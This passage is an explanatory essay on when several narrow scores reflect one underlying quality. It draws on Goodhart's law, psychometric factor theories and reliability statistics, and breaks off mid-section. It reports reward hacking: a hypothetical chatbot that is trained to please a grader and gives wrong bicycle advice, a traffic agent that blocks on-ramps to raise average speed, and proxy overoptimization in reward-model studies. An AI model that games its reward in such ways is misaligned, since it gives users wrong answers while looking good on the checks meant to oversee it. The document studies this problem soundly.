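# When Many Narrow Quality Measures Track One Underlying Quality

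## What would it mean for many measures to track one quality?

Quality is often hard to measure directly, so people measure several narrower things and combine the results. An intelligence test adds up scores on several subtests. A university weighs a researcher's papers and citations. Chatbot developers grade answers against lists of criteria, and often train the chatbot to score well on them. Such a set of scores is useful if the scores all reflect one underlying quality, and if they still do when somebody has a reason to raise them. People often take evidence for the first condition as evidence for the second.

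Take a chatbot that has to answer the question "How do I take the pedals off my bicycle?" An automatic grader gives each answer five marks out of ten, for correctness, clarity, completeness, relevance and brevity. Do the five marks reflect one thing, "a good answer"? Someone who says yes could mean any of three claims:

(a) The scores correlate across existing answers. An answer that does well on one mark tends to do well on the others.

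(b) A combined score predicts an expert's overall judgment. A bicycle mechanic who read the same answers would prefer the ones with the higher average.

(c) Training the chatbot to raise the scores makes its answers better.

The numbers in this table are fictional. Answers A to E come from the current chatbot, and the last row shows a typical answer after the developer has trained the chatbot to raise the average.

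| Answer | Correctness | Clarity | Completeness | Relevance | Brevity | Average | Mechanic's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.8 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3.8 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.4 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 6.6 | 7 |
| E | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8.2 | 8 |
| After training | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9.4 | 2 |

Across A to E, claim (a) holds for every pair of scores, even completeness and brevity, which one might expect to conflict. Claim (b) also holds, since the average puts the answers in nearly the same order as the mechanic does. Training then produces an answer with instructions to turn both pedals counter-clockwise, written in three crisp sentences that cite the manufacturer's manual. The left pedal of a bicycle has a reversed thread and loosens clockwise, so a reader who follows this advice tightens it. The grader missed the error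 because it had learned to treat a definite instruction and a mention of the manual as signs of correctness, since they usually accompanied correct answers in the old set. The new answer's average mark is higher than any before it, but the mechanic gives it a 2, compared with an average of 5.4 for the old answers.

The correctness score was a bad one, and a better grader would have caught the mistake. But both graders could have given identical marks on answers A to E, in which case checking those five answers would not have told them apart.

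Claim (c) also depends on how strongly the developer optimizes for the average. Suppose that, instead of training, the developer shows users whichever of the five answers has the highest average. The mechanic agrees with that choice, answer E. Light selection among ordinary answers worked here, and the problem arose with an answer unlike any of the five.

### Correlation, factors and proxies

The *variance* of a set of scores is the average squared distance from their mean, and it measures how spread out they are. The *covariance* of two sets of scores is the average product of their distances from their means, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. *Correlation* is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. For the average score and the mechanic's mark across A to E, it is 3.86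 / √(3.72 × 4.24), or about 0.97. The ten correlations between pairs of the five scores run from 0.67 to 0.99. Psychologists call it a *positive manifold* when every pair correlates positively, as here.

A correlation always belongs to some population. Add the trained answer to the table as a sixth case and the 0.97 drops to 0.25.

A *common factor* is an unobserved variable that would account for what several measures share. In the simplest version each measure follows the equation

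score = loading × F + e,

where F is the common factor, the *loading* is how strongly that measure depends on F, and e is everything else that moves the score. If all the variables have a variance of 1, and the e terms are unrelated to F and to each other, then the correlation between two measures is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. Analysts run this reasoning backwards, from the correlations they can see to a factor they can't, and other causal arrangements can produce the same correlations.

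The equation also shows why (a) does not lead to (c). A score can go up because F went up or because e did, and a reward based on the score is the same either way. High loadings mean that most of the differences between answers in the existing population came from F. They don't show whether F or e is easier to raise for someone trying to increase the score.

A *composite* is one score made out of several, like the average in the table. A *proxy* is any measure or composite that somebody uses in place of the quality they want, the *target quality*. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write this as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancy is independent of the goal and has a quarter of the goal's variance, the correlation between measure and goal is 1/√1.25, about 0.89.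 In their example, people use the impact of a scientist's work as a proxy for being a good scientist, and the number of citations as a proxy for impact. How maximizing M affects G depends on how often ξ takes extreme values, which can't be determined from the correlation alone.

The mechanic's mark is also only a stand-in for the target quality, since experts make mistakes too. Claim (b) compares a proxy with expert judgment because nobody has a direct record of that quality.

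### Goodhart's law

The gap between (b) and (c) is known as Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to target the amount of money in the economy to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had so far shown the most stable relation to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. That year, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and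 no deeper analysis.

The banks chose their targets using the best evidence they had for (b). Some of the disappointment may have been bad luck, since the strongest of several past correlations often owes part of its strength to chance. In this account, incentives matter more. People change their behavior when a target gives them a reason to, and authorities like to be able to show that they met the targets they set.

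The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* traces this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who in 1997 was following a 1996 text by Keith Hoskin. It makes a stronger claim than the original. Goodhart described a tendency in the relation between two quantities, but the popular version states it as a rule without exceptions. That rule is false for the developer who picked answer E, because the average was that developer's target and was still a good measure.

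People can game a target without lying. Hood and Piotrowska retell a 1950s cartoon, perhaps apocryphal, from the Soviet magazine *Krokodil*, in which a factory meets its annual target for nails, set in tons, by making a single gigantic one. An auditor who checked the reported weight would find it accurate.

### How language models learn from scores

*Optimization pressure* is how hard somebody pushes a proxy up, whether by selection, training or incentives. It is difficult to say how much pressure there was with central banks. Much of the experimental evidence on claim (c) comes from language models, the programs behind chatbots, because researchers can increase the pressure step by step and watch what happens.

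The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. Next they collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two answers to the same question is better, and use these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers with a single number. Training fits the scores so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often people prefer the higher-scoring one. In the usual formula, a gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. In the third step, the *reinforcement learning*, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This step repeats many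 times.

A reward model's score combines qualities that nobody has listed. Clarity, correctness, length and a confident tone all contribute to the score if they affected people's choices. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective".

*Best-of-n* is a simpler way to apply pressure. The language model writes n answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The language model doesn't change. Picking answer E was an example of best-of-5.

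Both methods move the chatbot's output away from what the starting model would have written, which matters because the reward model learned from answers like the starting model's. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its definitions on this shift. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward across the behavior of a *base policy*, meaning some ordinary way of acting before optimization. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimizing for the proxy produces less true reward than the base policy did. The definition of a proxy is therefore a test like (b), and reward hacking is a particularly bad failure of (c).

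One case is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But a system trained on average speed alone learned to block the highway on-ramps. Highway traffic then flowed freely and the average speed rose, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. By the true measure, this was about 25 times worse than the base policy. Human drivers hardly ever park on an on-ramp, so the data in which speed looked like a good proxy contained almost no examples of this behavior.

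The usual precaution is to penalize the model for drifting from its starting version. Researchers measure drift with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. For each answer the new model writes, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer is under the new model than under the starting one, then average over answers. Two identical models have a KL of 0. With a *KL penalty*, the training signal becomes the reward minus a coefficient times that logarithm. If an answer is 20 times more likely than it was under the starting model, the logarithm is about 3, and with a coefficient of 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points of reward. Training therefore favors an odd new kind of answer only if it scores clearly higher than a familiar one.

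KL also measures optimization pressure. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.8 for n = 5 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, because a model can change in ways that don't affect the reward. They advise against using KL to compare different methods, but it works well within a single method.

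### A "gold" scorer in place of the truth

Testing claim (c) requires measuring the target quality repeatedly as the pressure rises. This is very expensive with human judges, because the differences are small and each point on the curve needs many judgments. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. In their runs, the gold score first rose with the proxy score, then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. *Overoptimization* means pushing a proxy past the point where the true score stops improving.

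In this design, as in the real situation, a limited model imitates a judge more complex than itself. Later experiments have changed other parts of the design. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, also ran versions with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, because people often disagree about which of two answers is better and the original gold labels contained no disagreement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, applied the design to more recent models, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

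The gold score doesn't establish whether people would like the answers, because it is just another reward model's output. Laidlaw and colleagues, who also used a gold model in their chatbot experiment, decided against training on it directly because training could hack that model too if pushed far enough. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the gold and proxy models shared an architecture and learned from text in similar ways, so they may share blind spots that human readers lack. An answer that exploits a shared blind spot would raise both scores and be counted as an improvement.

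## Why do good scores tend to go together?

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared six rankings of the boys at a small preparatory school. Four were based on examinations in classics, French, English and mathematics, with an adjustment for age. The fifth was based on the smallest difference in pitch that each boy could detect, and the sixth ranked the boys who took music lessons by musical ability. All fifteen correlations among the rankings were positive, from 0.40 to 0.83.

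The correlation between French and classics is unsurprising, but the music results are stranger. Musical ability correlated 0.40 with pitch discrimination, 0.51 with mathematics and 0.63 with classics, so a boy's rank in music predicted his rank in classics better than it predicted his pitch discrimination. Spearman concluded that different mental activities correlate because they all depend, to different degrees, on a common function. He added in parentheses that it might be a group of functions, and left its nature for later work.

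### The one-factor model

Spearman's idea is the source of the common-factor equation, score = loading × F + e, in which e is now the part specific to one test. The rule that two tests correlate by the product of their loadings takes only a few lines to derive. If F and all the scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the correlation is the average product of the two scores. With λ₁ and λ₂ for the loadings, that product is

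(λ₁F + e₁)(λ₂F + e₂) = λ₁λ₂F² + λ₁Fe₂ + λ₂Fe₁ + e₁e₂.

F² averages 1. The other three terms average 0, since each multiplies two unrelated things. This leaves λ₁λ₂.

These loadings fit Spearman's data well: 0.96 for classics, 0.87 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.69 for pitch and 0.65 for music. In this table, the numbers above the diagonal are his correlations, and those below are the products of each pair of loadings.

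| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.84 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.77 | 0.70 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.60 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.45 | – |

Six numbers reproduce all fifteen correlations to within 0.07. Spearman thought this regularity was far too great to be chance, but he had data on very few boys. The correlations in the pitch column come from the 22 who took music lessons, and with that few, an observed correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.73.

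The positive manifold has held up better than the single factor. Spearman found an exception to the single factor when he compared two Latin tests with two French tests. What the Latin tests had in common correlated only 0.86 with what the French tests had in common, so each language also involved something of its own. Later researchers found many such clusters. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than with the ability to rotate shapes in the mind (Kovacs and Conway, 2019). The usual model today therefore has several broad factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, and above them a general factor, *g*, that accounts for their correlations. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021), *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests.

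### What might lie behind the correlations

The simplest explanation is that F exists. People differ in some property of the mind or brain that affects how well they do on every test. Kovacs and Conway quote the psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of this view, who called *g* "a distillate of the common source of individual differences in all mental tests". Supporters of this view have proposed many candidates for the source, including speed of information processing, working memory and brain size. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues accepted that such things play a major part in intelligence, but pointed out that psychologists don't generally accept any of them as the single cause.

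Kovacs and Conway make the more basic objection that saying people do well on all the tests because of *g* may just restate that the tests correlate. The mathematics of factor analysis guarantees a general factor whenever all the correlations in a table are positive.

Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations can arise without a general ability. In his theory, the mind has many small abilities, which he called "bonds", and each test draws on a sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 100 independent, equally important bonds, and each test uses 60 of them picked at random. Two tests will share about 36 bonds. If a score is the sum of its bonds, the correlation is about 36/60, or 0.6.

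More generally, if one test uses a fraction p of the bonds and another uses a fraction q, their expected correlation is √p × √q. As in the one-factor model, this is a product of one number per test. Thomson's theory gives the lower half of the table above if each subject uses a fraction of the bonds equal to the square of its loading, which is 92% for classics, 42% for music and in between for the other subjects.

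Van der Maas and colleagues recount three objections raised by Jensen and another psychologist, Hans Eysenck. If overlap explains the correlations, complex tests should have the highest loadings on *g*, but some very narrow tests have high loadings too. Some tests that seem to have nothing in common correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. And brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, although damage to shared bonds should impair many. All three objections rely on evidence beyond the correlation table. Thomson also never specified what the bonds were, which makes the theory hard to test.

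*Process overlap theory*, by Kovacs and Conway, builds on Thomson's theory but is more specific. In this theory, many tests share executive processes, such as keeping attention on the goal and ignoring distractions, while other processes are specific to verbal or spatial material. Strength in one kind can't make up for weakness in the other, so weak executive processes limit performance even when the other processes are strong. If a person has a 0.9 chance of getting through the spatial part of a puzzle and a 0.3 chance of getting through the executive part, the chance of solving it is 0.27, and perfect spatial ability would only raise this to 0.3.

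Kovacs and Conway use the bottleneck to explain why tests correlate less among people of high ability, whose attention seldom holds them back. They treat this pattern as established and cite studies from 2017. Van der Maas and colleagues looked at the earlier studies and found that the pattern had not replicated consistently. People's worst performances predict *g* better than their best ones, which also fits a bottleneck.

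To see whether such a mind would appear to have a general ability, Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 200 independent processes each: 50 executive, 50 verbal, 50 spatial and 50 for reasoning about new problems. A verbal or spatial item drew on about 6 executive processes and 14 specific ones, and a reasoning item on about 14 executive and 6 specific. The standard model with *g* at the top fitted the simulated scores well in all 200 runs, although no single process was involved in every item. The researchers chose those proportions themselves, and they present the simulation as showing that the theory could work. Real data from three existing datasets gave the theory less support, because only one kind of executive function made its own contribution to *g*, compared with three in the simulation. They attribute this largely to methodological problems in the earlier studies.

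*Mutualism*, the theory of van der Maas and colleagues, puts the explanation in childhood. Abilities start out unrelated and then help one another to grow. A child with a better short-term memory learns better strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. The equation comes from ecology, where biologists use it for species that benefit each other:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ.

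Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, that is, when each ability equals the level it would reach alone plus the help it gets from the others. If there are 16 abilities, every K is 3, and every M is 0.05, then each ability ends up at 12.

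In one simulation, the researchers gave 1,000 people 16 abilities whose limits were uncorrelated, and set every M to 0.05. The final abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor accounted for them. In another, they removed the mutual help and made the limits correlate at 0.5, as a common cause would. The results were almost the same. Mutualism also fits the finding that tests of babies hardly predict adult IQ, because in this model an ability's starting level doesn't affect its final level. But the researchers chose the values of M by hand, and measuring how much each real ability helps every other would take a lot of work.

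A correlation of about 0.5 between every pair of tests could come from a common cause with loadings of 0.71, from tests that each use half of Thomson's bonds, or from 16 abilities that help one another a little. A bigger sample would not separate these explanations, because all three imply the same table of correlations. Some versions do imply different correlations. For instance, if each ability helps only its neighbor in a circle, no factor model gives exactly the same correlations. Mostly, though, researchers need evidence from how scores develop with age, from brain damage, and from experiments. The four theories are also not the only possible explanations, since a rater's general impression of a person can make several ratings agree. Researchers who run factor analyses on the benchmark scores of AI models have the same problem.

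### Does the quality cause the scores, or do the scores make it up?

A thermometer reading goes up because the temperature does. Psychologists call such a measure *reflective*: the quality causes the score. Social status, on the usual account, works the other way round. People don't have a high income and a university degree because of their high socioeconomic status; they have high status because of the income and the degree. Measures that make up a quality are *formative*, and the equation reverses to

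quality = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …,

where each x is a score and each w is its weight. Some versions add a remainder for anything the scores leave out.

Kovacs and Conway think *g* is formative. They compare it to an index of national competitiveness, which summarizes a country's scores without causing any of them. An index can still be useful for prediction, and they don't object to using IQ tests that way.

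In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that the reflective model makes sense only if the unobserved variable really exists, independently of the measurements. On their view, it is inconsistent to fit such a model and then call the factor a convenient fiction, because that gives up the reason for using the model. But a good fit doesn't prove that the factor exists, because many different processes can generate the same data.

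They also limit what we can infer about any one person from a well-fitting model. Suppose that people at John's level of intelligence get a certain question right 70% of the time. Each of them might have a 70% chance, or 70% of them might always get it right and the rest never would. We can't tell which is true from a single test session. Nor does a factor that describes differences between people need to describe anything that changes inside John when he learns.

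The common use of *principal components analysis* adds to the confusion. This method finds the weighted sums of a set of scores that capture as much of their variance as possible. Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, points out that a weighted sum is formative, but that personality researchers had used such sums as evidence for five traits that cause behavior. When a reflective model with five factors then failed to fit their data, some of them concluded that the reflective method was at fault.

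Other researchers doubt that formative measurement is measurement at all. In *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (2011), the management scholar Jeffrey Edwards criticized a literature that includes work by Kenneth Bollen and Adamantios Diamantopoulos. According to Edwards, their position is that each formative measure should cover a distinct part of the quality, so dropping one removes that part. The parts don't have to correlate, and high correlations are a problem because they make the weights hard to estimate.

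Edwards replies that a sum of distinct things has no clear meaning. A survey designer would reject a question that asked for one rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness, and adding up the answers to three separate questions only moves the ambiguity from the question to the total. The meaning of the total also depends on how spread out the parts are. If two uncorrelated scores have equal weights but one has three times the standard deviation of the other, it accounts for 90% of the variance of the total. In a model with a remainder, the measures alone can't determine the weights. Analysts have to add at least two reflective measures of the quality or its effects, and which ones they choose can change the weights substantially. Edwards would rather measure each part separately, with several reflective questions for each.

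In *Avoiding measurement dogma* (2011), Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues, including Borsboom, reject the choice between reflective and formative models. A second thermometer adds nothing if the first is perfectly accurate, but a doctor who knows how a patient answers "do you sleep well at night" still wants to know whether the patient is planning suicide. The items correlate, and one may even cause the other, but they aren't interchangeable in the way the reflective model assumes. Rigdon and colleagues also object to formative models of social status, because these still treat it as one thing. They cite several studies in which a larger number of specific variables predicted outcomes better than a few global ones.

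Part of this dispute is about what counts as measurement, and someone making a decision can often leave that question open. If a university has decided to value teaching and research equally, it can add up the two scores without believing that a hidden variable causes both. But that decision gives it no reason to expect the scores to correlate, and a correlation wouldn't show that it had chosen the right things to add. Edwards makes a similar point about the opposite error. Measures that don't correlate may be formative, or they may just be bad reflective measures.

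The chatbot developer's five marks are of different kinds. Correctness is part of quality, because being correct makes an answer better. If the five marks rise and fall together, it may be because the chatbot's knowledge is stronger on some topics than others, which affects all five.

### Natural latents

Borsboom and colleagues give a basic statistical requirement for an unobserved variable behind a set of scores, which is that the scores should be statistically independent once the variable's value is fixed. Test theorists call this *local independence*. Among boys with exactly the same F, a high mark in French should not help predict the mark in mathematics. The one-factor model requires only a weaker version, in which the specific parts don't correlate.

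John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory behind AI alignment, define a related but stricter concept, the *natural latent*. They want to know when two observers who model the world differently will still arrive at the same unobserved variables. For a latent to be natural, the measures must be independent given the latent, which is local independence again, and the latent must be recoverable from any part of the measures, so that no particular measure is essential.

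The recovery condition is needed because local independence alone can be met trivially. Suppose the "latent" is the complete list of a boy's six scores. Given the list, one score can't help predict another, so local independence holds. But the list can't be reconstructed from half of the scores, so it fails the recovery condition. The bias of a bent coin approximately meets both conditions, because the flips are independent given the bias, and any few hundred flips are enough to estimate it.

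Spearman's F comes fairly close. In the one-factor model, the share of F's variance that a set of tests recovers is I/(1 + I), where I is the sum of λ²/(1 − λ²) over the tests. With the loadings above, all six tests recover 95% of the variance, the five without classics recover 89%, and pitch and music alone recover 62%. An observer with only those last two scores could estimate F only roughly. A common factor can therefore satisfy local independence perfectly and still fail to be a natural latent if there are too few tests or the loadings are too low.

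Both conditions concern the joint distribution of the measures and the latent variable. They can hold whether the latent variable causes the measures or merely summarizes them, so passing this stricter test doesn't show what will happen when someone changes one of the measures.

### Raising one score from outside

Suppose a common cause, F, lies behind all the marks at Spearman's school. If a teacher drills the boys on the questions that will appear in the mathematics examination, e for mathematics goes up but F doesn't, so no other mark changes. If the teacher could raise F by one standard deviation, mathematics would go up by 0.75 standard deviations, classics by 0.96 and music by 0.65. A change in F should produce gains in proportion to these loadings, so a gain in mathematics alone suggests that something else changed. Studies of coaching can look for this difference.

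On Thomson's theory, the result depends on which bonds the teaching strengthens. In the example with 100 bonds, a lesson that strengthened all 60 of the mathematics bonds equally would raise the score on any other test about 60% as much as the mathematics score, since the other test uses about 36 of those bonds. A lesson that strengthened only bonds no other test uses would not raise any other score.

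If process overlap theory is right, the teacher should first find out what is holding each boy back. One boy might have a 0.9 chance of managing the mathematical part of a problem and a 0.3 chance of staying focused for long enough. Perfecting his mathematics would raise his chance of solving the problem from 0.27 to 0.3. Doubling his chance of staying focused would raise it to 0.54, and should help him in French as well.

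Under mutualism, a real improvement in one ability can spread to the others over time. In the example with 16 abilities, raising the limit of one by a point eventually raises that ability by 1.14 points and each of the others by 0.19. The other fifteen together gain 2.9 points, more than the ability the teacher worked on. Drilling the boys on the examination questions would not have this effect, because it raises the mark without improving the ability.

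Training the ability with the highest loading may not help either. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated one system in which a single ability strongly influenced all the others, and another in which all the others strongly influenced that ability. It had the highest loading in both, but training it would improve the others widely in the first system and hardly at all in the second. They give this sort of complexity as one reason why training working memory, for example, may not raise general intelligence, even though the two are highly correlated.

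A formative quality improves when one of its parts improves, even if the others stay the same. For example, a pay rise improves a person's socioeconomic status even if their education doesn't change. If the chatbot developer defines quality as the average of five properties, and the answers really become one point clearer, quality goes up by a fifth of a point. But if a grader starts giving the same answers one more point for clarity, the average rises by the same amount even though the answers are no better.

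## How much does combining many measures help?

Suppose for now that nobody is trying to raise the scores. A developer has a fixed set of chatbot answers and wants to know which ones are good. One grader's marks are a rough guide, so the developer averages marks from several graders. This works well if the graders make different mistakes, but if they all overrate answers that cite the manufacturer's manual, the average for those answers will also be too high.

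To see how much averaging helps, write each score as

score = q + c + u.

Here q is the target quality. The *shared error*, c, is the same in every score that an answer gets, and the *specific error*, u, differs from score to score. Suppose that q, c and all the u's are unrelated. Averaging J scores leaves q and c as they were, but the specific errors partly cancel, and the variance of their average is only Var(u)/J. The average score then has a variance of Var(q) + Var(c) + Var(u)/J, and its covariance with q is Var(q). Dividing the square of that covariance by the product of the two variances gives the squared correlation between the average and the quality:

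Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(c) + Var(u)/J).

For example, let Var(q) = 1, Var(c) = 0.25 and Var(u) = 1. Taking square roots gives these correlations:

| Scores averaged | Correlation with quality | Correlation if c were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| No limit | 0.89 | 1 |

Going from one score to five brings most of the benefit. The next fifteen add 0.05, and no number of scores gets past 0.89.

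The developer can't tell how large c is from the scores alone. Any two of them correlate at 1.25/2.25, or 0.56, and they would do the same if q had a variance of 1.25 and there were no shared error. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in general in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If we take any quantity that varies from answer to answer, add it to the quality and subtract it from every grader's error, the scores don't change. The developer therefore needs outside evidence, such as an expert's marks, or an assumption about the form of the shared error.

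One expert isn't quite enough, because the expert's own mistakes look like an error that all the graders share. If those mistakes have a variance of 0.25, a developer who treats the expert's marks as the truth will estimate Var(c) at 0.5, twice its real value. With two experts whose errors are unrelated, the developer can subtract one expert's marks from one grader's and the other expert's marks from another grader's. The covariance of the two differences is Var(c). Afrin and Shihab recommend two very different sources, such as an exact automatic check and a separate language model, because similar experts may make similar mistakes.

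### Reliability coefficients

The *reliability* of a score is how well it would agree with another score obtained in the same way. In 1910 Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula for how reliability grows as a test gets longer:

reliability = Jr / (1 + (J − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between two single measures. The result is the correlation to expect between the average of J measures and the average of another J of the same kind. With r = 0.56, it is 0.86 for five measures and 0.96 for twenty. But in the example above, the average of twenty scores correlates only 0.88 with the quality. The formula counts everything the scores have in common as signal, so reliability approaches 1 even when part of what they have in common is error.

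The most popular reliability coefficient is *Cronbach's alpha*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach described in 1951:

α = J/(J − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of their total).

If all the items are equally variable, alpha is given by the Spearman–Brown formula with r as the average correlation between items. A high alpha doesn't show that the items measure one thing, though researchers often take it as a sign that they do. For example, a questionnaire could have ten arithmetic problems and ten questions about how much people enjoy parties, with a correlation of 0.5 between items of the same kind and zero between items of different kinds. Its alpha would be 0.86, well above the 0.7 that researchers often ask for, even though someone who is good at arithmetic but dislikes parties could get the same total as someone with the opposite traits.

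*Omega-hierarchical* is closer to what people want from alpha. It is the share of the total's variance that comes from a factor common to all the items:

ω = (sum of the items' loadings on the general factor)² / variance of their total.

Omega-hierarchical is 0 for the questionnaire. If arithmetic items correlated at 0.2 with party items, omega-hierarchical would be 0.53 and alpha would be 0.91. But neither coefficient separates quality from shared error. For example, if one biased grader marks all twenty items, the bias becomes part of the general factor.

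A language model playing a survey respondent can produce a high alpha for the wrong reason. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared models' answers with those of real people on 68 survey items. In one condition, alpha was above the human value in 79% of comparisons, while subscales that were distinct among humans collapsed into one. The paper attributes the high alphas to the small spread of the models' answers, but a small spread by itself usually lowers alpha. The paper's explanation for the collapse, that a model playing a character applies one general attitude to every question, seems to explain both results better.

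### Does it matter how one weights the measures?

When the measures correlate positively, their weights matter little. The statistician Samuel Wilks showed in 1938 that, under mild conditions, any two composites with positive weights correlate almost perfectly once they contain enough positively correlated measures. For example, if ten measures all correlate with one another at 0.5, their plain average correlates at 0.99 with a composite that gives them weights of 1 to 10.

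The choice of weights matters more when measures are negatively correlated. Suppose one committee gives completeness three times the weight of brevity and another does the opposite. If the two measures are equally variable and correlate at r, the committees' totals correlate at (6 + 10r)/(10 + 6r). This is 0.85 when r is 0.5, but 0.14 when r is −0.5. When r is −0.8, it is −0.38, so answers that score high with one committee tend to score low with the other. The committees then have to decide which property they value more, because they can't get that from the data. Negative correlations may also appear among candidates who were already selected on their total, since a candidate who was weak on one measure had to be strong on another to pass.

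*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an example in which equal weights predicted better than regression weights. The task was to predict faculty ratings of 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon from their entrance examination scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their undergraduate colleges. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, compared with 0.38 for regression weights tested on students who had not been used to estimate them. The admissions committee's earlier ratings correlated only 0.19 with the faculty ratings, though this comparison covered just 23 students.

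Regression can do worse than equal weights because it fits its weights partly to chance patterns in the sample. Dawes suggests that it needs at least 15 to 20 cases per predictor to do better. Half of the Oregon sample has about 18, so that comparison was near that threshold.

Someone still has to choose the measures and know whether a higher value of each indicates better or worse quality. Dawes predicted couples' happiness from how often they made love minus how often they fought, and the result correlated 0.40 with their own ratings. Adding the two rates would have been a mistake, and no amount of data on the correlation between them could have revealed it. In another study that Dawes describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression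 on the coded features did. Experts can be good at noticing the relevant features but bad at combining them, which is a reason to be careful about treating an expert's overall rating as the truth.

No choice of weights removes an error c that enters every score equally. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted average is still q + c plus a weighted sum of the specific errors.

### The rater's general impression

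A common source of shared error is the person doing the rating. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of different qualities were suspiciously similar. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated 0.58 with ratings of leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character. Thorndike attributed this to the *halo effect*, in which a rater who thinks well of somebody in general gives them high ratings for everything.

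The effect of halo on an average depends on whether the marks come from one rater or several. With the variances above, and with c as a rater's mistaken general impression, the average of five marks from one rater correlates 0.83 with the quality. With one mark from each of five raters, the correlation is 0.89 if they form their impressions independently, because the mistaken impressions then also partly cancel. If each of the five raters gives five marks, the correlation is 0.96.

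Perhaps the clever cadets really were better leaders, though. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, point out that Thorndike had only compared the correlations with common-sense notions of what they ought to be. They propose measuring at least two traits by at least two methods, so that researchers can see whether scores agree because they concern the same trait or because they come from the same method. One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren by Kelley and Krey, who used ratings by classmates and a word-association test. These are the results for two of the traits, with reliabilities in parentheses:

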